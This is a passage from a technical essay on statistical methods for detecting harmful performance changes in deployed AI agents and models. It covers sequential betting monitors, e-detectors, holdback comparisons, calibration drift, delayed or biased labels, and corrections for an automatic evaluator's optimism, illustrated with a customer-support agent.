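A monitor that responds only after harm occurs can't be relied on to prevent the first catastrophe. The team can decide in advance to withdraw an update after a single event, but this policy means accepting more false alarms and still doesn't protect the first victim. If even one event is unacceptable, the team needs a safeguard that works before the agent acts, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion. Blocked attempts will be more common than completed harmful deletions, so the team can monitor blocked attempts with far less data. A low rate of blocked attempts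 is reassuring only if reviewers catch nearly all harmful attempts.

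## Harm that begins after approval

An update can work well for months and then start to fail. The support agent's payment provider may change its interface, the agent's stored memories may fill up with outdated refund rules, or customers may start asking about a product that the instructions don't cover. The detection times in the previous section were all for harm that begins with the first task. A simple betting monitor takes much longer to detect harm that begins later.

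Suppose a version fails 3% of its first 1,000 scored tasks, well below the 5% limit, and then starts failing 8%. The gambler's bet, tuned to 8%, multiplies wealth by 1.6 after a failure and by 0.968 after a pass. During the good period, the logarithm of wealth changes on average by

$$0.03\,\ln 1.6 + 0.97\,\ln 0.968 \approx -0.017$$

per task. After 1,000 tasks, the gambler has lost a factor of about $e^{17}$, or 25 million, and has to win it all back before the alarm at 100. At the growth rate of 0.0081 per task, this takes about (4.6 + 17.0)/0.0081 ≈ 2,680 tasks instead of 570. With 20 scored tasks a day, that is 134 working days, in which an agent that handles 400 tickets a day produces about 1,600 failures beyond the limit. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the better the version performed at first, the longer the alarm takes.

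Adaptive stakes solve only part of the problem. Under the rule that Timans and colleagues use, the gambler stakes nothing while the observed failure rate is below the limit, and so loses nothing in the good period. But that rate is an average over all the scores so far. If the failure rate is 3% for 1,000 tasks and then rises to 8%, the average takes about 670 more tasks to pass a 5% limit, and the gambler doesn't begin to bet until then.

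The team could also reset wealth to 1 every week. Each reset would carry its own 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 weeks could approach 40%.

### Dividing the starting stake

To keep the lifetime limit, the team can divide a single starting stake among many gamblers, each of whom starts at a different task. Gambler $j$ starts at task $j$ with

$$w_j = \frac{1}{j(j+1)},$$

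which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These amounts add up to 1. Each gambler holds cash until it is time to start, so the group has a total wealth of 1 at the beginning and no average gain while the update is acceptable. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the group as it did to one gambler.

The team doesn't have to track the gamblers separately. If $L_t$ is the payout on task $t$, here 1.6 or 0.968, the procedure is:

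1. Start with $M_0 = 0$.
2. Before task $t$, add $w_t$ to the money in play.
3. After the score arrives, multiply by the payout, so that $M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1}+w_t)$.
4. Raise the alarm when $M_t \ge 100$.

In the example, gambler 1,001 starts just as the harm begins, with about a millionth of the original stake. To reach 100 alone, this gambler needs about

$$\frac{\ln(100 \times 1{,}001 \times 1{,}002)}{0.0081} \approx 2{,}280$$

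tasks. The saving is modest here but grows with the length of the good period.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that under a lifetime false-alarm limit, every method's delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the good period, even if the method knows exactly what the data look like before and after the change. The penalty from the weights above is about twice that logarithm. Weights that fall more slowly, in proportion to $1/[j\ln^2(j+1)]$, reduce the 2,280 tasks to about 2,050.

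Starting fewer gamblers helps more. If the team scores 20 tasks a day and starts one gambler each morning, the harm begins after 50 days, and gambler 51 has 1/2,652 of the stake instead of a millionth. The alarm then takes about 1,550 tasks, or up to 20 more if the harm begins after that day's gambler has started.

### E-detectors

The team can shorten the delay further by giving every new gambler a full stake of 1. The total amount staked then grows without limit, so the lifetime guarantee is lost, but another guarantee takes its place. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-detector as a nonnegative process $M$ with

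$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ as long as no harm has begun. An e-process has 1 on the right-hand side instead. There are two standard forms, both older than the general theory:

$$\text{CUSUM:}\quad M_t = L_t\,\max(M_{t-1},\,1) \qquad\quad \text{Shiryaev–Roberts:}\quad M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1)$$

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic is the wealth of the richest gambler, while the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the total wealth of all the gamblers. Both statistics start at 0.

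With an alarm threshold of $b$, the average run length (the expected number of tasks before a false alarm) is at least $b$. In the Shiryaev–Roberts form, the gamblers bring in 1 unit of new money per task and on average make no profit from acceptable updates, so their average wealth at the alarm is at most the average number of tasks up to that point. Their wealth at the alarm is at least $b$, so the average number of tasks is too. CUSUM never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts total, so with the same threshold it raises an alarm no earlier, and the same bound applies.

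A gambler who starts betting when the harm begins needs about ln(100,000)/0.0081 ≈ 1,430 tasks to reach a threshold of 100,000, however long the good period was. The CUSUM version raises the alarm when the number of failures in any recent stretch of tasks reaches 22.9 plus 6.4% of the number of tasks in that stretch.

| Monitor | Guarantee | Harm from task 1 | After 1,000 good tasks | After 5,000 good tasks |
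|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler, alarm at 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 570 | 2,680 | 11,100 |
| Weighted mixture, alarm at 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 660 | 2,280 | 2,680 |
| E-detector, alarm at 100,000 | At least 100,000 tasks on average before a false alarm | 1,430 | 1,430 | 1,430 |

The last two rows count only the money of the gambler who starts just as the harm begins. Gamblers who start a little earlier or later also win, so monitors that add up all the gamblers' wealth raise the alarm much sooner than those rows suggest. If harm begins after 1,000 good tasks, a rough calculation gives a delay of about 1,600 tasks for the mixture and 750 for Shiryaev–Roberts, but still about 1,300 for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when the team has no reliable way to calibrate a lower threshold for CUSUM, because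 at the same threshold it has the same guarantee and never raises the alarm later than CUSUM.

### Choosing a guarantee

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, recommend limiting the lifetime probability of a false alarm when one would have unacceptable consequences, and controlling the average run length (the average time to a false alarm) when occasional false alarms are tolerable. A monitor with a lifetime limit below 100% may never raise a false alarm, which makes its average run length infinite. A monitor with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise one eventually.

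For the support team, a lifetime limit on false alarms suits an alarm that automatically and permanently withdraws an update. If the alarm only prompts an engineer to look at some tickets, a false one wastes an hour, and faster detection matters more than the limit. An e-detector can also keep running across weekly updates to protect the whole service. Few versions last long enough to collect 1,000 scores, but damage from ageing memories can carry over from one version to the next.

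A long average run length can still allow frequent early false alarms. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first task half the time, and otherwise at task 200,000, also has an average run length of 100,000. E-detectors exclude such rules. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that with a threshold of $b$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ tasks is at most $t/b$. At 20 scored tasks a day, a threshold of 100,000 limits the chance in the first working year of 250 days to 5%. If an automatic scorer handles all 400 daily tickets, the team reaches 100,000 tasks in that year and the bound rises to 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. Raising the threshold to 2 million restores the 5% limit and delays detection by about 370 tasks, less than a day of traffic.

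A team with a fixed retirement date for a version can use the same bound to set its threshold. If the version will be in use for at most 5,000 scored tasks and the team accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm in that time, it can set the threshold at 5,000/0.01 = 500,000. Even alone, the best-placed gambler then needs only about 1,620 tasks to reach it, compared with 2,280 in the mixture.

In practice, false alarms may be much rarer than the guarantee suggests, because the figure of 100,000 applies to a version that fails exactly 5% of the time. If tasks fail independently and the chance of failure is always 3%, CUSUM at this threshold has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in a billion tasks.

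### A bad update or a changed world

A rollback would help only if the earlier version would do better on today's tickets, and the team can't determine that from an alarm about the failure rate. The best way to find out is to keep the earlier version running on a holdback.

Suppose the update's failure rate has risen from 3% to 8%. If the holdback's rate has also risen to 8%, something else has changed, such as the payment system, and a rollback would not lower the failure rate. If the holdback is still at 3%, a rollback would remove the whole increase. If the holdback is at 6%, a rollback would remove 2 of the 5 points, and the team would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the other 3.

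An update that was fine when the team approved it can later do worse than the holdback. For example, new tickets may arrive that only the old instructions cover. The approval test's result was correct for the earlier tickets, but the team should still consider a rollback because the old version now works better.

Random assignment makes this comparison trustworthy even when conditions keep changing. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) treats the possible outcomes under each version as fixed and relies only on the randomness of the assignment, so its time-uniform intervals remain valid when outcomes follow trends or depend on one another. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) extends the approach to outcomes that arrive late. For example, its method can estimate at any date how much more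 revenue the company would have had by then if every user so far had received the new version instead of the old one.

The team can detect a difference that appears late by using the paired bet from the previous section in an e-detector. In that section's example of shared tickets, one gambler reached 20 after about 610 pairs. In the same example, a gambler who starts when the harm begins needs about 2,350 pairs to reach 100,000. A reviewer who scores 20 answers a day would take 235 working days to score those 4,700 answers, so late harm is hard to catch this way without an automatic scorer.

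The two versions must also run under the same conditions. If engineers repair a broken payment connection only for the live version, the holdback will look worse than it would after a proper rollback. If both versions write to the same memory, mistakes by one can spread to the other.

### Testing inputs and outcomes separately

Without a holdback, a team can still learn something about the cause by monitoring inputs and outcomes separately. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that makes predictions and later receives the correct answers. It distinguishes a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and answers does not, from a concept shift, in which that relationship changes. For a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a younger group of patients would be a covariate shift, and a new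 microbe that is especially dangerous to children would be a concept shift.

WATCH builds on conformal test martingales, the betting tests for changed data from the previous section. The monitor gives each observation a score, such as the size of the prediction error, and ranks it among the scores of reference observations. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, every rank is equally likely too. A gambler's profit from predicting the ranks is therefore evidence that something has changed.

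WATCH runs two of these tests in parallel. One monitors only the inputs. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses its output to give more weight to reference observations that resemble the new inputs. The main test ranks the prediction errors against this reweighted reference set. WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too severe to adapt to if both tests detect a change, and a concept shift if only the main test does.

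In an experiment with medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 observations. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. An ordinary conformal test raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH adapted and did not. In a test on photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when slight brightness changes affected just under half of the images, but it raised one when severe changes affected 70%.

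Prinster and colleagues also measured detection delays for concept shifts, with 200 runs per data set. They compared WATCH with the risk monitors of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which track how often the intervals miss the true value.

| Data set | WATCH, lifetime limit of 1% | Risk monitor, lifetime limit of 1% | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Risk monitor, average run length of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
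| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under a lifetime limit, but the gap was small on two of the three data sets under the average-run-length guarantee. WATCH also has an advantage in this comparison because it can react to any change in the pattern of errors, not only to a higher risk.

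WATCH's false-alarm guarantee assumes that the classifier's weights are correct, so an alarm can also mean that the system adapted badly to a harmless shift. In the first four versions of the paper, the main theorem also omitted a condition on how new observations may depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations. WATCH tests a hypothesis under which the condition holds, so the correction doesn't affect the paper's experiments.

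For the support agent, the inputs would be tickets and the outcomes would be pass or fail. Monitoring both could show whether failures rose because more customers were asking for booking changes. But if the success rate fell on the same kinds of tickets, either new instructions or a fault in the payment system could be responsible. Both would look like a concept shift, and only a holdback could distinguish them.

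### Monitoring stated probabilities

Some harm doesn't show up in the failure rate at first. An agent that passes a ticket to a person when its confidence is low depends on that confidence being calibrated, so that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, a test for changes in calibration.

PITMonitor records where each outcome falls within the model's predicted distribution, a value called the probability integral transform (PIT). For example, if the actual delivery time is at the 80th percentile of the model's prediction, the PIT is 0.8. For a perfectly calibrated model, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 0 and 1, the model is overconfident.

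PITMonitor ranks each new PIT value among all the earlier ones and bets on the rank, using a histogram of past ranks to choose the bet. It uses the weighted mixture described above, with a new gambler at every observation. Farran derived the mixture's one-line update and proved the lifetime false-alarm limit. A model that has always been overconfident won't set off an alarm, because PITMonitor tests only for change.

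Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of drift, with 2,500 observations before the drift began and 2,500 after. The predictions came from a neural network that was well calibrated at first. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit, and detected the drift in all the others. On average, it took 77 observations to detect a sudden change, 189 to detect a gradual one, and 1,919 to detect a change that started in part of the input space and spread.

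ADWIN, an older detector that compares averages within a window of adjustable length, did better on every measure. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams and had average delays of 27, 27 and 115. But ADWIN doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over an unlimited stream, and the 0.9% applies only to 2,500 stable observations. Four other common detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% or more of streams.

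PITMonitor also estimates when the change began. The average error was 1.2 observations for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones, which is precise enough for a team to check whether the change coincided with a release. For the spreading change, the error was more than 1,800 observations, because the method tends to find the largest change rather than the first.

Farran notes that the alarm may also go off when calibration improves, so someone has to inspect the histogram before acting. Detection can also be slow after a long stable period. The histogram takes time to adjust, and observations made after the change join the reference set, so later ones look less and less unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) prevent this dilution by comparing new data with a fixed reference set. Liu and colleagues found that even with a fixed set, the delay rose about ninefold when the change came after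 4,000 normal observations. Their method, which starts new gamblers over time, was two to five times as fast after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations.

### When a change alarm never stops

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for live data. The support agent gets different tickets on Mondays than on Saturdays, and a run of similar tickets often follows an outage. Given enough data, a test of exchangeability can detect such patterns even if the agent handles every ticket well.

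Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how often this happens in a real application. They added a Kalman filter to three pretrained forecasting models to correct each model's forecasts as new data arrived. A conformal test martingale ranked the filter's latest error among those from the past 250 steps. When the martingale's wealth reached 20, the system flagged a change in conditions and made the filter adapt faster.

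Han and Qu ran the system on five data sets, including weather, electricity and traffic, without adding any errors to the data. They tried three variants with three random seeds for each model, which made 135 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most about seven runs should have raised an alarm. All 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each. The runs are far from 135 independent pieces of evidence because they shared data sets, but the failure occurred on all five data sets.

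When Han and Qu fed the full system artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs raised alarms. On exchangeable artificial scores, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the betting code was not at fault. Part of the problem was that each step's 96-step forecast overlapped with the next in 95 steps, which made consecutive errors similar. The filter's adaptation may also have contributed.

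The system's response to the alarms increased its error. During a difficult episode in the weather data, the martingale triggered an alarm every 5 to 10 steps and the filter never settled. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor, and the average error over the run rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, the error exceeded the experiment's divergence limit in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this to one part of the response, which partially reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty.

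Replacing the martingale with an e-detector did not help. Both the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts forms raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000, because they relied on the same assumption about the scores as the martingale. The most useful part of the system was a simple rule that limited the influence of extreme errors and did not depend on a statistical guarantee.

A conformal alarm is evidence that the data aren't exchangeable, meaning that their order matters. A harm monitor tests whether performance is within the team's limit, and doesn't require exchangeable scores. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for conformal tests, treats the response to an alarm as a separate decision. The support team could sensibly respond to a conformal alarm by scoring more tickets, and withdraw the update only if those scores show harm.

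Han and Qu recommend testing the deployed monitor on data where nothing is wrong and publishing the number of alarms. The support team could do this by randomly splitting live traffic between two identical copies of the incumbent and running its comparison monitor on them. Any alarm would be false. If alarms came more often than the guarantee allows, the team would know, before rolling back a good update, that an assumption had failed.

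## Missing, late and biased evidence

The monitors described so far need a correct score for each task soon after the agent finishes it. The support agent handles 400 tickets a day and the reviewer scores 20, so nobody checks the other 95%. Some outcomes take weeks to appear, an automatic evaluator makes mistakes, and the agent's decisions can change what the team observes. These problems all have partial remedies, but each remedy requires either additional trusted scores or an assumption that the live data can't confirm.

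### Predicting errors without labels

If labels (correct answers or trusted scores) are missing, a team can train a second model to predict the first model's error on each task, and give the monitor those predictions instead of real errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) found that such predictors are usually inaccurate. In its main tests on tabular data, they explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error. But an inaccurate predictor may still rank tasks roughly by error, so the paper uses it only to flag tasks that probably have a high error.

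They use labelled data from before release to set the flagging rule's two thresholds: a level $q$ above which a real error counts as high, and a level of predicted error above which the monitor flags the task. They try a grid of threshold pairs, discard any pair for which more than 20% of the flags are wrong, and keep the remaining pair that catches the largest share of high errors.

After release, the monitor counts flags. Let $E$ be a task's real error, and let $S = 1$ if the monitor flags the task. Then

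$$P(E>q) \;\ge\; P(S=1,\,E>q) \;=\; P(S=1) - P(S=1,\,E\le q).$$

The team can estimate $P(S=1)$, the share of live tasks that are flagged, without labels. It can't observe the last term, the share of false flags, so it uses the value from the labelled data. This is valid if, on average, false flags are no more common in live use than in that data. The monitor then applies the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the share of high errors instead of the average loss.

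For the support agent, a high error is a failed task. Suppose 5% of tasks failed in the labelled data, and the monitor flagged 3% of all tasks correctly and 1% falsely. If it now flags 8% of live tasks, at least 7% have failed, provided the assumption holds. With a tolerance of 3 points, the alarm threshold is a failure rate of 8%. The 7% bound is below that, so the monitor will not raise an alarm however much data it collects.

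Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a more sensitive test that compares the 7% with the earlier share of *flagged* failures. That share was 3%, so the alarm line drops to 6% and the monitor can raise the alarm. However, this test looks for a rise in flagged failures, which can happen without a rise in total failures. With a tolerance of 1 point, an update could set off the alarm if its failures shifted from tasks where the predictor misses them to tasks where it flags them.

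The table compares this test with a monitor that averages the predicted errors. The first two rows cover artificial shifts in four data sets. The other rows cover US census data, where models trained on one state's 2014 records predicted incomes in other states and later years.

| Test | Flag monitor | Average of predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts: harmful shifts detected | 83% | 67% |
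| Artificial shifts: share of alarms that were false | 11% | 41% |
| Census: harmful shifts detected | 48% | 1% |
| Census: share of alarms that were false | 1.9% | 19% |
| Census: average delay after the shift | 427 observations | 1,645 observations |

In the artificial shifts, each monitor was compared with a version of itself that had access to the real errors, so the 83% and the 67% refer to different sets of shifts. On the census data, the better monitor still missed about half of the harmful shifts. The assumption about false flags held only approximately. In a check on simulated live data, the share of wrong flags almost always stayed below 25% but sometimes reached 40%.

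All these tests changed the data but kept the model fixed. An update changes the model, and the predictor was trained on the earlier version's errors. If new instructions make the agent fail in an unfamiliar way, the monitor may not flag the failures. If they make correct replies look unusual, the monitor may wrongly flag enough of them to raise a false alarm. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring an approved version as its tickets change than to evaluating a new one.

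### Correcting cheap scores with a few trusted ones

A team that can label a few tasks in every batch doesn't have to assume anything about the predictor's accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few trusted labels to correct a large number of the predictor's scores. GLIDE's software implements the method, as in the simulated troubleshooting assistant described earlier.

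Suppose a model judges all 2,000 tickets in a week, and the reviewer scores 100 of them chosen at random. The estimated failure rate for the week is

$$\hat R = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{unreviewed}} - \bar J_{\text{reviewed}}\right),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the failure rate according to the reviewer, each $\bar J$ is the failure rate according to the judge in one group of tickets, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the reviewer fails 9% of the sample and the judge fails 6% of the same tickets but only 4% of the rest, the sample was probably harder than average. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 9% + 4% − 6% = 7%.

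Because the reviewer's tickets are a random sample, the judge's expected failure rate is the same in both groups. The term in brackets therefore averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is far too lenient. If the judge passes everything, the estimate is the same as it would be without the judge.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge agrees with the reviewer. Suppose 8% of tasks fail. If the judge catches three quarters of the failures and wrongly fails another 1% of tasks, the best weight is about 0.8, and the 100 reviews are as informative as about 240 reviews without a judge. If the judge catches only half the failures and wrongly fails 4% of tasks, the best weight is about 0.43, and the 100 reviews are as informative as only about 125. Giving that second judge full weight would make the estimate less precise than using the reviewer's scores alone.

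The team must calculate each week's weight from earlier weeks' data. Choosing the weight after seeing this week's scores could fit it to their chance errors, and the bet would no longer be fair. GLIDE's procedure starts with a weight of 1, because there are no earlier data, and then keeps the weight between zero and a fixed maximum. If that maximum is 1, estimates can range from −100% to 200%, and the software rescales them to between 0 and 1 before applying its confidence sequence. The wide range slows the test somewhat, because part of the confidence sequence's width depends on it.

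This monitor averages over its whole history, so it too reacts slowly when harm follows a long good period. GLIDE suggests averaging only the most recent batches, but each new window then needs its own share of the error budget.

### Choosing which tickets to review

The reviewer can select some tickets with higher probability than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to use a fixed labelling budget where labels are most informative and still draw valid conclusions. The reviewer can correct for the uneven selection by weighting each reviewed ticket by one divided by its probability of selection.

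Suppose the judge flags 100 of the week's 2,000 tickets. The reviewer checks all 100 and a random 100 of the other 1,900. She finds 60 failures among the flagged tickets and 3 among the others. Each of those 3 represents 19 tickets, so the estimate is 60 + 3 × 19 = 117 failures, or 5.9%. The unweighted failure rate in the 200 reviewed tickets is 31.5%. Weighting removes that bias, but one more failure among the unflagged tickets would raise the estimate by almost a full point, so the team shouldn't make the sample of unflagged tickets too small.

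Not all methods of this kind suit a live monitor. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) gives guarantees for selective labelling that hold at any sample size and any stopping time. According to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), another recent method that combines model predictions with human labels assumes that the data are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Live tickets rarely meet that condition.

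### Labels that arrive late

Sometimes the correct label arrives for every task, but too late to act on quickly. Customers may report a fraudulent card payment only weeks after it happens, and some medical outcomes take years. The framework of Podkopaev and Ramdas also covers labels that arrive in delayed batches, because a gambler who places a bet on Monday can wait until Friday for the result. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but any harm continues during the wait.

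The next table gives the expected number of failures beyond the 5% limit before an alarm at wealth 20, for an update that fails 8% of tasks. It assumes that the service handles 400 tickets a day and that the team eventually learns the result of every ticket the update handles.

| Wait for each result | Update handles 5% of traffic | Update handles all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| 7 days | 15 | 95 |
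| 30 days | 29 | 371 |
| 180 days | 119 | 2,171 |

A small release prevents more than 90% of the expected excess failures when results take 30 days to arrive, but it doesn't reduce them when results are immediate, as an earlier section showed. A faster test would hardly help with the 30-day wait, since the test itself accounts for only 11 of the 371 failures. The small release delays the decision from about 31 days to about 49, so customers wait longer for the update if it is good.

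While they wait, many teams monitor proxies, which are signals they can measure without labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested three kinds of proxy on about 590,000 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The proxies tracked the distributions of the fraud model's scores and inputs, and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored five further 30-day windows, with artificial changes that grew from one window to the next.

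| Artificial change | Windows in which the proxies reacted |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to inputs, and some labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Fraudulent payments relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The last result follows from the design. The proxies used only inputs and model outputs, and neither had changed, so the readings had to match those from the undisturbed data. The case matters in practice because criminals may deliberately imitate the payments of honest customers.

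The proxies also reacted to a change that did no measurable damage, so a reaction isn't evidence of harm. In the first window with added noise, the model's F1 score, which combines missed frauds and wrongly flagged payments in one number, was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. Solozobov counted a reaction whenever the combined proxy score differed by more than 0.05 from its value in an undisturbed run of the same window, which a live team wouldn't have.

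Solozobov combines the age and completeness of the labels with two measures of model and data quality into a score for how well the evidence still supports decisions. With no change in the data, this score was 0.51 after 30 days without new labels, 0.42 after 60 and 0.04 after 180. When the link between inputs and fraud changed, it was 0.24 after 60 days. These figures depend heavily on decay rates that Solozobov chose, and they don't measure how many frauds or false accusations occurred while labels were missing. The score could help a team decide when to request urgent labelling.

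Another common proxy is the model's own confidence. If that confidence is calibrated, its average is a good estimate of accuracy. Solozobov warns that this estimate becomes unreliable when the correct answers change, and tends to be too high.

### Why the first labels can mislead

The labels that arrive first are rarely a random sample. Suppose 40% of customers answer a satisfaction survey promptly if the agent failed them, but only 10% do if it succeeded. If the true failure rate is 5%, a day's 400 tickets produce 8 reports of failure and 38 of success, so the observed failure rate is 17%. Early labels can also make the failure rate look too low. For example, a customer may confirm a successful booking within minutes but discover a missing refund only on the next bank statement.

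A betting monitor makes this bias worse over time, because the condition for a fair bet applies to the scores the monitor receives. If failed tasks report sooner, the monitor's wealth can grow even when the update is acceptable. A simple remedy is to score every ticket at the same age, for example by recording after 30 days whether the customer has complained. The team must then leave out all tickets younger than 30 days, including those whose customers have already complained.

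To get an answer sooner, a team can estimate the total number of complaints from the early ones. If 60% of complaints have historically arrived within a week, a team that receives 12 in the first week can expect about 20 in total. Solozobov points out that this works only if the reporting pattern stays the same, and an update can change it. If new instructions tell customers how to report a problem, 80% of complaints may arrive in the first week. If the total is still 20, the team would then see 16 in the first week, predict 27, and might withdraw an update that had caused no extra failures.

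### Subtracting an evaluator's optimism

An automatic evaluator may score a new version too high. Random reviews can correct the estimated live failure rate, but an approval gate needs a limit on the evaluator's bias when comparing two versions. Lonkar estimates that bias for each candidate by having a trusted procedure, such as a panel of human reviewers, score both versions on a separate sample of tasks.

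Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's expected gain over its comparator according to the trusted procedure, and let $\mu$ be the expected gain according to the everyday evaluator. The evaluator's optimism is $b = \mu - \Delta$, so

$$\Delta = \mu - b.$$

A lower limit on $\Delta$ therefore needs a lower limit on $\mu$ and an upper limit on $b$. Lonkar gets both from Hoeffding's inequality for independent observations. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a difference between two versions lies between −1 and 1. The gap between the evaluator's difference and the trusted one lies between −2 and 2. With $n$ tasks for the evaluator and $m$ separate tasks for calibration, the limits are

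$$L_\mu = \bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}, \qquad U_b = \bar w + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average gain according to the evaluator, and $\bar w$ is the average gap on the calibration tasks. The limits fail with probabilities of at most $e$ and $c$. If both hold, then $\mu \ge L_\mu$ and $b \le U_b$, and therefore

$$\Delta \;\ge\; L_\mu - U_b.$$

This final limit fails with probability at most $e + c$. The gate compares it with the smallest gain worth having or, for a protected measure, with the largest tolerable loss. As candidates accumulate, $e$ and $c$ shrink to keep the total error probability across all limits within one budget.

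Suppose the evaluator estimates a 15-point gain for the support team's candidate on 20,000 tasks, and a calibration sample of the same size shows that it overstates the gain by 5 points. With $e = c = 0.5\%$, the allowances for sampling error are 2.3 points for the estimated gain and 4.6 points for the overstatement. The lower limit on the real gain is 15 − 2.3 − (5 + 4.6) = 3.1 points.

### What the correction prevented, and what it cost

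Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be good, with a real gain of 0.25 on the scale from −1 to 1, or harmful, with a real loss of 0.10. Both gates required a gain of at least 0.05. The uncorrected gate used only the evaluator's lower limit, and its results were the same for all three sample sizes.

| Evaluator's optimism | Uncorrected gate: campaigns that accepted a harmful candidate | Corrected gate: campaigns that accepted a harmful candidate | Corrected gate: good candidates accepted with 5,000 tasks per sample | Same, with 20,000 |
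|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 | 65.7% | 100% |

Without correction, optimism adds directly to a candidate's apparent gain. With optimism of 0.10, a harmful candidate appears to gain nothing and fails, but with optimism of 0.25 it appears to gain 0.15 and passes. About three campaigns in 3,000 contain no harmful candidate by chance, so the uncorrected gate probably accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign that had one.

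The uncorrected gate also accepted every good candidate, while the corrected gate rejected between a quarter and a half of them at the smallest sample size. Lonkar doesn't explain why the share of rejected good candidates falls and then rises as optimism increases. By Lonkar's planning formula, it takes about 85,000 tasks per measure for the first candidate and 158,000 for the tenth to be reasonably sure of accepting a candidate whose real gain is 0.10 above the threshold. Four fifths of these tasks are calibration tasks that need trusted scores.

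A team with that many trusted scores may not need the evaluator. The calibration sample contains trusted scores for both versions, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to those scores gives a tighter limit. In the example with 20,000 tasks, the trusted gain is about 10 points and the allowance is 2.3, so the lower limit is 7.7 points instead of 3.1. Even in the simulation with 5,000 tasks, a direct test would have accepted almost every good candidate.

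The correction becomes more useful with a bound that tightens when the evaluator and the trusted procedure mostly agree. If their comparisons differ by 1 on the 0-to-1 scale in 5% of tasks and match in the rest, an empirical-Bernstein bound cuts the 4.6-point allowance to about 0.8 points. Lonkar mentions such bounds as an alternative but doesn't test them.

The calibration tasks must also resemble the tasks in the main test. In another simulation, the evaluator's optimism was 0.25 in the main test but only 0.05 in the calibration sample. After the correction, harmful candidates still appeared to gain about 0.10, and the gate accepted at least one of them in each of the 3,000 campaigns, even though each sample had 100,000 tasks. A team could make this mistake by calibrating on easy tickets, or by reusing the optimism it measured for an earlier update whose replies had a different style. All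 these results come from artificial data.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even a perfect record of outcomes can give the wrong answer about a system's performance if the system influenced those outcomes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that predicts which hospital patients will need an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and can book a follow-up appointment after five days. If the appointment prevents a readmission, a correct warning looks like a false alarm because the patient was not readmitted.

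Suppose the model flags 100 patients who would each have a 60% chance of readmission without a follow-up appointment. Doctors book appointments for 80 of them, which halves those patients' risk. On average, 20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.3 = 36 patients return, so the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, appears to be 36% instead of 60%. If busy doctors later book only 40 appointments, the figure rises to 48%, although the model hasn't changed.

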